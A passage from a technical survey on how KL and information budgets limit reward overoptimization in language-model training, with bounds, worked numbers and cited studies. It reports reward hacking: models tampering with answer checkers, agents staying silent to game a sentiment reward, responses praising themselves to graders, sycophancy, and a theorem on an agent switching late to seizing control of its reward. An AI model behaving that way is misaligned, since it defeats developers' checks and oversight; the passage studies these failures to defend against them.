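The proof reuses the square-root bound on proxy error. Mutual information is symmetric, so I is also the average KL between the distribution of the scores given the choice and their ordinary distribution. For the draws in which option i wins, let KL_i be the same divergence computed from option i's score alone. By the data-processing inequality, KL_i is no larger than the KL for all the scores together. The square-root bound, with the option's ordinary noise as the reference, then gives Δ_i² ≤ 2σ²·KL_i, where Δ_i is the option's mean noise when it wins. Averaging over the winners gives E[Δ_T²] ≤ 2σ²I. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so (E[Δ_T])² ≤ 2σ²I as well.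 The argument does not require the scores of different options to be independent.

Picking at random from the ten highest scores uses less information than always picking the highest. It leaves ln 10 nats of uncertainty about the choice, so I falls to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The limit is then 3.03, and the actual average is about 2.65.

Real differences in quality also reduce I. If one option is better than the rest by ten standard deviations, it scores highest on almost every draw, so both the information and the average overestimate are close to zero. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 options, one of them better than the others, and found that the overestimate and the bound both fell as its advantage grew from 1 to 4 standard deviations.

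The bound can also be far above the actual bias. If someone uses the first option's score only to decide which of the other 999 to pick, I is again 6.9 nats, but the chosen score is unbiased. For the highest of several independent Gaussian scores, Russo and Zou also prove a lower limit on the squared error, so the link to information is not just an artifact of the proof. However, this limit is guaranteed to be positive only when I exceeds 20 nats, which would take 485 million equally likely options.

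### Scores that come from n data points

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, consider a learner that receives a sample S of n independent examples and outputs a hypothesis W. If the loss of every fixed hypothesis on a random example is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then

|E[ L(W) − L̂(W) ]| ≤ σ√( 2·I(S;W) / n ).

The n appears because averaging n independent examples divides the scale of the noise by √n.

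This applies to the earlier setting, where n judges each score every response between 0 and 1, so σ is at most 1/2. With 1,000 equally good responses and 100 judges who score by coin toss, the limit is 0.19, and the best average score exceeds the true score by about 0.16. The PAC-Bayes bound for the same 6.9 nats is 0.25 at 95% confidence. It is higher because it has to hold on 95% of draws, whereas the new bound limits only the average over draws.

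I(S;W) measures all dependence of the choice on the data, including harmless dependence. In Russo and Zou's example, a biologist measures many markers with Gaussian data and reports the average of the one with the highest sample variance. The choice depends entirely on the data, but a Gaussian sample's variance is independent of its average, so the reported average is unbiased. Russo and Zou use the information between the choice and the reported statistics, which is zero here. Xu and Raginsky prefer I(S;W) because it is often much easier to calculate.

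### How a KL budget caps information

Now let a policy π depend on the scores while the reference π0 does not. Write π̄ for the average policy, which is π averaged over all draws of the noise. Since log(π/π0) = log(π/π̄) + log(π̄/π0), averaging over draws and responses gives

E[ KL(π‖π0) ] = I + KL(π̄‖π0),

where I is the mutual information between the scores and one response from π. The last term is never negative, so I is at most the average KL. A policy that stays within K nats of the reference therefore overstates its rewards through noise by at most σ√(2K) on average.

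Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, use the fact that the average KL from the policies to a fixed reference distribution is smallest when the reference is π̄, where it equals the mutual information I. They also point out that PAC-Bayes gives a mutual-information bound when the prior is the learner's average output, a connection they say Russo, Zou, Xu and Raginsky had overlooked.

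Xu and Raginsky use the identity to derive the KL penalty in a new way. They start with a learner that minimizes its sample loss plus a penalty on I(S;W). Computing I(S;W) requires the unknown distribution of the data, so they replace it with the average KL from a fixed distribution, which is at least as large by the identity. The solution is the Gibbs posterior, called the tilted policy in RLHF terms. For losses between 0 and 1, they also quote a bound on its average error from noise, equal to 1/(2βn) in the notation used here. With 100 judges and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.1. If each judge scores each of 1,000 equally likely responses by coin toss, the actual error is about 0.05 and the KL is about half a nat.

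A KL budget can be a very wasteful way to limit the exploitation of noise. With a uniform reference over 1,000 responses, always picking the highest-scoring one takes 6.9 nats. If the responses are equally good, all 6.9 nats are information about noise, and the overestimate is 3.24 standard deviations. If one response is better by ten standard deviations, the KL is still 6.9 nats, but nearly all of it belongs to the second term of the identity, and there is almost no overestimate. Changes in length, format or style that would happen under any draw of the noise also add to the second term and use up the budget. Developers can estimate the KL from a single run, but to measure I separately, they would have to repeat the training with new judges or newly trained reward models and compare the resulting policies.

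For the identity to hold, the reference, like a PAC-Bayes prior, must not depend on the noise.

### Errors common to every draw

Like the bound for n judges, this one does not cover an error that every draw repeats. If every reward model overrates the odd string C by 3 points and a policy always outputs C, I is zero but the proxy error is 3 points.

The other half of the identity limits errors like this one. Split the proxy error into a shared part, b, and noise that averages to zero over draws. The average value of b depends only on the average policy π̄, so the square-root bound applies to it with KL(π̄‖π0) as the KL. If b is sub-Gaussian with scale σ_b under the reference, and the average KL is at most K, the mean error rises by at most

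σ√(2I) + σ_b√(2·KL(π̄‖π0)) ≤ √(σ² + σ_b²)·√(2K).

With both scales equal to 1 and K = 8 nats, the limit is 4 if all the KL goes into noise, 4 if it all goes into shared errors, and 5.7 if half goes into each. Reducing information about the noise shrinks only the noise term. The shared-error term still requires a value for σ_b, which is as hard to find as σ was for the whole proxy error.

### What an average over draws hides

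Suppose a procedure returns a fixed option 99% of the time and the highest-scoring of the 1,000 options the other 1%. The mutual information between the scores and its choice is at most 0.07 nats, and its average overestimate is 0.03. But one run in a hundred produces an overestimate of about 3.24, so the low average doesn't rule out a large overestimate for a developer who trains only one model.

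Xu and Raginsky use mutual information to derive a guarantee for individual draws, but it requires many judges. With scores between 0 and 1 and 6.9 nats of information, their theorem needs about 28,000 judges to ensure that the error exceeds 0.1 on at most 5% of draws. For 1,000 responses, adding up the chances of failure gives the same guarantee with about 530.

Max-information is a stricter measure that directly limits the probability of rare failures. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the smallest k, in bits, for which learning the choice makes no dataset more than 2^k times as likely as before. A bad combination of data and choice is then at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the choice were independent of the data. An approximate version allows a small extra probability of failure.

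Picking the best of 1,000 equal options has a max-information of about 10 bits, which means it can raise the probability of a large error by at most a factor of 1,000. A fixed option's noise exceeds 4 standard deviations with probability 0.0032%, so the winner's noise exceeds that level with probability at most 3.2%, close to the true figure of 3.1%. The procedure that picks the winner only 1% of the time also has a max-information of 10 bits, so this measure reflects its rare failures. Limiting max-information is like a quantilizer's cap on the density ratio, while limiting mutual information is like a KL limit.

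Rogers and colleagues also show that a bound on mutual information gives only weak protection against rare failures. Suppose an analyst chooses a hypothesis test after looking at the data and wants at most a 5% chance of a false discovery. If the choice has 1 bit of max-information, a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme when there is no real effect) of 2.5% is low enough. If the analyst knows only that the mutual information is 1 bit, their correction requires a p-value of about 7·10⁻²¹. They show that this correction usually improves on the earlier one by Russo and Zou.

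Differential privacy is a practical way to limit both mutual information and max-information. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For n people, the output's mutual information with the data is at most ε²n/2 nats. With σ = 1/2, Xu and Raginsky's bound then limits the average error from noise to ε/2 for any n. The limit on max-information covers rare failures. With 10,000 independent people and ε = 0.02, max-information is at most 5.9 nats if we allow a failure probability of 0.1%. An event with a one-in-a-million chance on fresh data then has a probability of at most 0.14% on the data the procedure used.

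Ordinary mutual information can be infinite for a harmless procedure, such as reporting the mean of some Gaussian measurements, because one real number can carry unlimited information. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this problem with conditional mutual information (CMI). They imagine n pairs of examples, with a coin toss deciding which member of each pair the learner receives. CMI measures how much the learner's output reveals about the coin tosses to someone who can see all 2n examples. It is at most ln 2 nats per pair, so it is always finite. For losses between 0 and 1, the average generalization error is at most √(2·CMI/n). A learner that reveals one of 10,000 examples and nothing else has a CMI of 0.69 nats, so its average generalization error is at most 0.012.

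Steinke and Zakynthinou state that their measure, conditional mutual information (CMI), is still an average and does not give high-probability guarantees. A learner that overfits completely with probability p has a CMI of only about p·n on n samples, so the bound cannot rule out failures with probability below CMI/n.

### Using the same scores repeatedly

Developers usually reuse a set of scores as they compare checkpoints, change settings and train again, and each decision can depend on earlier results. Russo and Zou model this as an analyst who asks a series of questions about one dataset, choosing each question after seeing the previous answers. The information from successive answers adds up by the chain rule, and they suggest setting a fixed limit on the total and stopping when the analyst reaches it.

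If the analyst gets exact answers, the error after k questions can grow as √(k/n). Feldman and Steinke note that in the worst case this is no better than splitting the data into k parts and using each part once. Adding noise to every answer helps because it limits what the analyst learns about chance features of the sample. Russo and Zou show that with suitable Gaussian noise the error grows only as k^(1/4)/√n. Ignoring constants, that reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.01 for 10,000 questions and a million data points.

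*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2024) gets a similar improvement by answering each question from a small random part of the data. If question t uses w_t examples and has r_t possible answers, the answers together reveal at most 4·Σ w_t(r_t − 1)/n nats of information about the sample. For example, a thousand yes-or-no questions, each put to one judge drawn at random from 10,000, reveal at most 0.4 nats in total. A further step in the analysis shows that the answers are accurate with high probability, and the required sample size depends on the allowed failure probability only through logarithms.

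Analyses that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. Rogers and colleagues construct a pair in which the first has very few possible outputs and the second satisfies a common relaxed form of differential privacy. Running them in that order reveals the entire dataset.

Training in rounds creates a related problem. If developers make the trained policy the new reference and train again on the same scores, the measured KL resets to zero, but the information about the scores carries over because the new reference already depends on their noise.

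### Private best-of-N

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) applies these ideas to best-of-N. It addresses the risk that the responses a system selects can reveal whose preferences trained its reward model. Its first method draws N responses from the reference, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each proxy score, and returns the response with the highest noisy score. This is equivalent to the softened best-of-N that Aminian and colleagues studied, with β as the scale of the noise. As N grows, it approaches the tilted policy with penalty weight β.

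The same noise also gives differential privacy. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, noise of scale β = 2Δ/ε makes each response ε-differentially private. Jain and colleagues work through a case in which Δ is 0.1, the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.35, and the policy they want to match has a coverage coefficient (1 + χ², in the notation used earlier) of 2. The β that minimizes their bound on lost true reward is about 0.25. This is enough noise for privacy at any ε of at least 0.8, so requiring that level of privacy does not worsen the bound.

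However, an ε of 0.8 only weakly limits total information. With 10,000 people's data, the bound ε²n/2 is 3,200 nats. The KL gives a much tighter limit, because the tilted policy with β = 0.25 is at most 2 nats from the reference if the proxy rewards span a range of 1. Privacy losses also accumulate, so under the simplest accounting, 100 responses with ε = 0.8 each have a combined ε of 80.

If the errors are Gaussian under the reference, the method's mean proxy error approaches 0.35²/0.25, or 0.49, as N grows. Ordinary best-of-N has no such ceiling, and for Gaussian errors its mean proxy error grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N). (The paper prints this as σ/log N, which would shrink as N grows.) If all the variation in scores is error, ordinary best-of-N reaches 0.49 at about N = 8. In experiments with two language models and four reward models, ordinary best-of-N got worse beyond some N, while the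 private methods did not.

Adding noise can't correct errors that the reward model makes in the same way for everyone. For any value of β, the bound includes a term equal to the reward model's error times the square root of the coverage coefficient. This term is about 0.49 in the example. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method limited to sampling from the reference and reading proxy scores can guarantee a loss below a quarter of that term. Developers don't know the coverage coefficient, so they can't check whether they meet the threshold at which privacy doesn't worsen the bound. A second method doesn't rely on that threshold. It uses a chi-squared penalty and separates the privacy noise from the penalty weight.

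### Rewarding progress on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, published in June, take an approach that does not limit information at all. They reward an agent for improving its predictions on a fixed set of hidden test examples, and each step's reward is the previous loss minus the new loss. Summed over training, the intermediate losses cancel, leaving only the first loss minus the last. If Δ_n is the largest gap between the test-set loss and the true loss for any model the agent could become, then

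total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ_n,

however many steps the agent takes. For 1,000 possible models, 10,000 test examples and losses between 0 and 1, the excess 2Δ_n is at most 0.046 with 95% confidence.

This bound holds even if the agent learns a great deal about the test set, because it already allows for the worst model in the class. However, the class has to be small relative to the test set, and a large neural network can memorize a test set. In one experiment, an attacker who saw only the released scores, but could request them repeatedly, raised the apparent improvement above the true one by 3.24, while the limit calculated for the intended class was 1.64. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, testing on a fresh subsample each time, and releasing the result only once each kept the excess below the limit. These defenses work by restricting what an attacker can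 learn from the scores, which matters again once the class is too large for the worst-model bound.

The reward must also be negative when the agent gets worse. If developers replace negative rewards with zero, an agent can forget and relearn the same thing and receive a reward each time. As with a PAC-Bayes bound, any flaw in the loss itself remains in the reward.

### Information about the true reward

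*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different mutual information, I(r; r̂), between the true reward and the proxy reward. A larger value of this one is safer, but the designers must supply at least that many bits about what they want. Two hundred thousand yes-or-no comparisons, for example, can supply at most 200,000 bits.

Their agent knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best that a policy can do when chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies still. The lower baseline is the true reward that a highly capable agent gets by maximizing an unrelated reward. Under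 their conditions, avoiding catastrophe by improving the proxy would take an impractically large I(r; r̂). They conclude that designers must limit the agent's capabilities instead, and that the right limit produces safe and valuable outcomes.

The two baselines show why information about the true reward and information about the scores need separate names. Neither the untrained robot nor the capable agent with a random reward has any information about the true reward. The robot does little harm because its behavior is also independent of any random reward. The capable agent's behavior depends heavily on the random reward, and a limit on information about the scores would reduce this dependence.

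## Is the reference policy a safe point to measure from?

Every limit so far concerns change from the reference policy. If the reference already behaves badly, a policy can behave just as badly with a KL of zero. A KL budget keeps a policy close to behavior that people trust only if the reference is also close to that behavior, with KL measured in the right direction.

Let π_T be a trusted policy, such as the way careful human experts would respond. For any policy π,

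KL(π‖π_T) = KL(π‖π0) + E_π[ log(π0/π_T) ].

A KL budget limits only the first term on the right. The second term is large if π favors responses that the reference gives much more often than the experts would.

### What imitation training controls

Developers usually build a reference policy by imitation, training it to predict text that people wrote. Its average loss is E_π_T[−log π0], which equals the entropy of π_T plus KL(π_T‖π0). Training cannot change the entropy, so it makes KL(π_T‖π0) small, but safety requires KL(π‖π_T) to be small.

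KL(π_T‖π0) averages over the experts' responses, so it barely changes if the reference policy gives a small probability to a behavior the experts never show. A probability of one in a million raises this divergence by only a millionth of a nat. But by the earlier formula for rare events, a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can show that behavior 76% of the time.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with a single yes-or-no choice. The trusted policy π_T never takes a harmful action, the reference π0 takes it 0.5% of the time, and the new policy π copies the reference exactly. KL(π_T‖π0) is then 0.005 nats and KL(π‖π0) is zero, but KL(π‖π_T) is infinite. The third divergence can be infinite however small the first two are.

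KL(π‖π_T) is infinite because the experts' probability of taking the action is exactly zero. If they took it once in a billion times, the divergence would be only 0.07 nats, because the new policy still avoids the action 99.5% of the time. The more serious danger is that optimization will make the new policy take the action much more often than the current 0.5%.

### Why better imitation may not help

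Cohen and colleagues prove that, in new situations, a better imitator does not necessarily leave less probability on things people never do. They study an ideal imitator based on a theory of prediction called Solomonoff induction.

The imitator treats every computer program that makes predictions as a hypothesis about how the demonstrators act. As in the compression bounds for language models, a program b bits long starts with a weight of 2^−b, which favors simple hypotheses. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it sees more behavior, and predicts with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

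Suppose an event E has never happened in the data. Every program has a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to another behavior X. The two fit the data equally well, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to write, the variant keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Summing over the variants of all programs shows that the imitator must give X a probability of at least 2^−Δ once E has happened. A policy that then switches to X has a KL from the imitator of at most Δ·ln 2, so a switch that takes 20 bits needs at most 13.9 nats.

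The theorem applies this argument to the pursuit of reward. A program can describe a near-optimal policy without listing its actions, by searching for a policy whose expected utility exceeds some value v. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U the agent's utility function, and p the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. For every v below the best achievable utility, some policy exceeds v and has

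KL ≤ ( d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) )·ln 2.

An agent can follow the reference policy until E happens, which uses none of its KL budget, and then switch. The constant d covers the code for the search and the switch. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a valid but looser bound.) The bound is on the KL over the rest of the agent's life, however long that is, and it is the same whether the demonstrators were careful or reckless. If the agent can only get near-maximal reward by taking control of the reward, a KL budget larger than this bound does not prevent it from doing so.

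More training data changes only K(E), which grows very slowly as the events that have never happened become more complicated to describe. One simple event of this kind is the clock reaching step T. Writing down T takes about log₂T bits plus a small overhead, so a thousand times as much data adds roughly 10 bits, or 7 nats, to the bound. An agent that can wait needs even fewer bits, since some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

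This is more worrying when the budget is larger. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary computer code, and describing a search procedure, a utility function and an event probably takes more than that, so the theorem does not show that a 20-nat budget fails. It is more relevant to agents that run for a long time under a per-token limit. At 0.02 nats per token, an agent has a total budget of 1,000 nats after 50,000 tokens, enough for a switch of more than 1,400 bits.

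### An experiment with silent teachers

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether simple behaviors remain reachable when the reference policy is a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model, as the reference. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive the student sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

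The researchers first tried the usual penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked. Once the agent had discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a fixed budget per conversation into the policy. At each token the agent chooses how much of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe only agents that optimized successfully.

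The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more rewards before the conversation ends. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for that switch or for guaranteeing silence, but they still used almost all of it to move toward silence.

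Most of the KL came from the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further empty replies, so each one added little. Suppose the reference gives the first empty reply a probability of 1%, the next three 10%, 50% and 90%, and each later one 99%. Twenty empty replies in a row then add up to 7.9 nats. If each had a probability of 1%, the total would be 92 nats.

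Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. Lowering the KL per token therefore did not make the agents behave more like the reference policy.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the policy with less optimization, and usually found that policy's behavior more complex or unpredictable.

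| Comparison | Less optimized policy judged better | Less optimized policy judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

If a policy within 10 nats of the reference always does something, the reference must do it at least once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent while a student apologized for bothering them. They infer that the agents are more than 10 nats from human behavior, though nobody measured this.

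This is one small experiment with a crude reward, and the agent's policy had a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. It supports the claim that an optimizer can steer a good predictor into a simple pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't test the claim that highly rewarded behavior tends to be simple because it is optimal, since silence is simple under any reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that no real system performs Solomonoff induction. They treat Solomonoff induction as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction, and take its failure as a warning about predictors that come closer to it.

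### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a reference policy that never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would. If π0 ≤ π_T for every action, the second term in the identity for KL(π‖π_T) cannot be positive, so any policy within K nats of the reference is also within K nats of the demonstrators.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed such an imitator in earlier work. It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 it asks a person what to do. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator must also give the third action zero probability. An ordinary Bayesian average of the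 two hypotheses would give that action a positive probability.

The guarantee requires the true description of the demonstrator to stay in the set, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the membership threshold α is smaller than δ times that description's initial weight. If the description is long, its initial weight is tiny, so α must be tiny too. The set then holds more hypotheses, and they disagree more often.

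The main drawback is that the agent has to ask for help. For the imitator itself, the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so requests become rare. They can still add up to a lot of work, since a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the theorem and produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Staying close to human behavior also limits how far the agent can surpass people. Running the method exactly takes too much computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might miss an important possibility.

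In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead make the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward, so this protection does not depend on what a reference policy would do. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of new plans. If L is 100, even a 1% chance of receiving −L outweighs the best possible reward from a new plan.

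### Pretrained and supervised references

The reference policy is usually a pretrained model or one further trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Either can already behave in ways that developers don't want.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and asked them to choose, as an AI assistant, between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers. The standard pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Making the misaligned choice certain takes 0.8 nats of KL divergence from a model that makes it 45% of the time, and 2.4 nats from one that makes it 9% of the time. But random guessing would score 50%, so the 45%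 may partly reflect a model with no clear preference, and choosing an action on a test is not the same as carrying it out.

The difference persisted after SFT and preference training. Even when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added stories. A supervised reference policy can therefore retain tendencies it learned in pretraining.

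SFT can also introduce new habits at rates too low to notice. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in which they could either find the answer or tamper with the program that checked it. They first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions that a stronger model had written and that had passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After SFT the models almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate in one 7-billion-parameter model to 96%. Without the SFT stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model never learned to cheat, even with SFT. If a reference cheated as often as its training examples did, a policy would need a KL divergence of only 4.4 nats from it to cheat every time.

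Screening each example may not be enough either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning on answers that were all appropriate in their own setting but taught the model behavior that was wrong in another. On tests about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%.

How the starting model was prepared also matters. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that when training against a written grading rubric began from a model fine-tuned on a teacher's answers, 75.2% of the final responses contained references to the rubric or praise for their own correctness. The figure was 1.7% when training began from a model that had learned from a teacher's guidance on its own responses. Telling the grader to ignore such claims cut the first model's score from 0.83 to 0.40 and barely changed the second's.

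The two kinds of reference can differ in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Every pretrained model shifted toward an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and generally shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. Giving up a correct answer when the user merely objected was mostly absent from pretrained models but present in every version with further training, including those trained with SFT alone. Giving in to objections would therefore require more KL divergence from a pretrained reference, but using that reference would not remove the shift toward suggested answers.

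Researchers dispute how much sycophancy comes from SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across three open models and three tests, the SFT version already had at least 85% of the final model's sycophancy score. Later training raised the score in only four of nine cases. Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more than doubled after DPO. On the tests Yang and colleagues used, DPO raised the same model's scores by at most 4 percentage points. Whether an SFT model is a good reference for sycophancy may depend on which kind of agreement developers measure.

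A low cheating rate in the reference policy is also a poor predictor of what training will do. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with exploitable checks. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem also changed the timing.

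### When a weak reference holds the policy back

If a limit on divergence from the reference policy blocks a rare harmful behavior, it also blocks an equally rare solution to a hard problem, because the divergence needed to produce a behavior depends on how rare it is under that policy, not on whether it is good or bad.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on school mathematics problems in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models, using either a rule that checked the final answer or a language model that judged it, and chose the best penalty weight they could find.

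| Model and source of reward | Before training | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule as the reward, the penalty lowered the weaker model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and barely affected the stronger model's. With the judge, which the models learned to exploit by adding stray brackets and formatting tags, the penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model. These results fit the idea that a penalty does the most harm when the reference is weak and helps most when the reward is easy to exploit, though two models are weak evidence for a general pattern.

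If no good reference policy exists, developers can use a poor one for comparison instead of keeping the trained policy close to it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask people to compare the behavior of a policy trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy. They use these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, then train again. In simulated tasks known for reward hacking, this matched or beat the other methods they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone.

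### Resetting the reference

Another response to a weak reference is to replace it during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), on long training runs for reasoning models, reports that as the policy improves, the KL term comes to dominate the objective and the updates shrink. Its recipe therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which resets the measured KL to zero.

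There is a theoretical case for resetting the reference when the reward is correct. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strong penalty toward a fixed reference keeps the policy far from the best one, while a weak penalty can let training suppress the best response along the way. In the paper's example, the reference gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. Training first moves probability to other fairly good responses, so the average reward rises while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty and improve the policy only locally, but together the stages reach the best policy for the reward. If the reward is a flawed proxy, that policy is the one that exploits the flaw most fully.

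Resetting the reference therefore removes any overall limit on how far the policy can move, even if every stage stays within its own limit. Suppose a behavior has a probability of one in a million under the original reference, and each stage may move the policy at most 0.1 nats from the latest reference. If the policy uses each stage's full allowance to make that behavior more likely, its probability rises as follows.

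| Stage | Probability of the behavior | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 98% | 0.1 | 13.5 |

The seven stages use 0.7 nats in total, but the final policy is 13.5 nats from the original. Without resets, 0.7 nats could raise the behavior's probability to at most 6.9%. Each reset makes the current policy the new reference, so what it has already learned no longer counts as movement. After the second stage, the reference shows the behavior 8.7% of the time.

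A larger drift is not always harmful. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and measured true quality with a stronger reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resetting the reference policy during training raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62% to 78%. Resets also helped two of the three other models substantially and made almost no difference to the third. On a broader set of instructions the results were mixed, and for the largest model a fixed reference did better, at 52.8% against 49.2%.

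In theory, i stages with penalty weight β have the same optimum as a single stage with weight β/i, as in the earlier example with four updates. But when Ackermann and colleagues lowered β for the Pythia model, no value matched the results with resets. They attribute the difference to the path that training takes, because reward models tend to be wrong at sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy greatly changes the score, and long training within each stage leads to flatter regions. Penalizing the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, did better still in most of their tests. Their argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, and they warn that a reward model could also be wrong across a broad, flat region.

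So a developer who resets the reference and still wants a limit on total drift has to keep the original model and measure the KL from it too. Caps on the density ratio are easier to combine because they multiply. A cap of 2 in each of the seven stages would keep the probability of the one-in-a-million behavior below one in 7,800.

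## Do reported KL values measure the divergence from the reference?

Even a developer who keeps the original model can't compute the exact KL from it for whole responses. The calculation is easy for the next token, because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. But for whole responses the sum runs over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens. Training logs therefore contain estimates from sampled responses, which can be noisy, and some of these estimates don't average to KL(π‖π0). Common training code also logs a correct KL while applying a penalty that does not restrain it.

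### Three estimators

Sample a token y from π and let w = π(y)/π0(y). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways to estimate the KL from this one token:

k1 = log w

k2 = ½·(log w)²

k3 = log w + 1/w − 1

The average of k1 under π is the KL by definition, so k1 is unbiased. But k1 is negative whenever the reference gives the token more probability than π does, and the positive and negative values largely cancel, which makes the average noisy. k2 is never negative, but its average only approximates the KL. k3 adds 1/w − 1 to k1. The added term averages zero under π, so k3 is also unbiased. The term tends to be high when k1 is low, and the sum is never negative.

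Suppose the reference answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and training makes "yes" more likely. The table gives each estimator's average and, after the ± sign, its standard deviation for a single sample.

| P(yes) after training | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 ± 0.199 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
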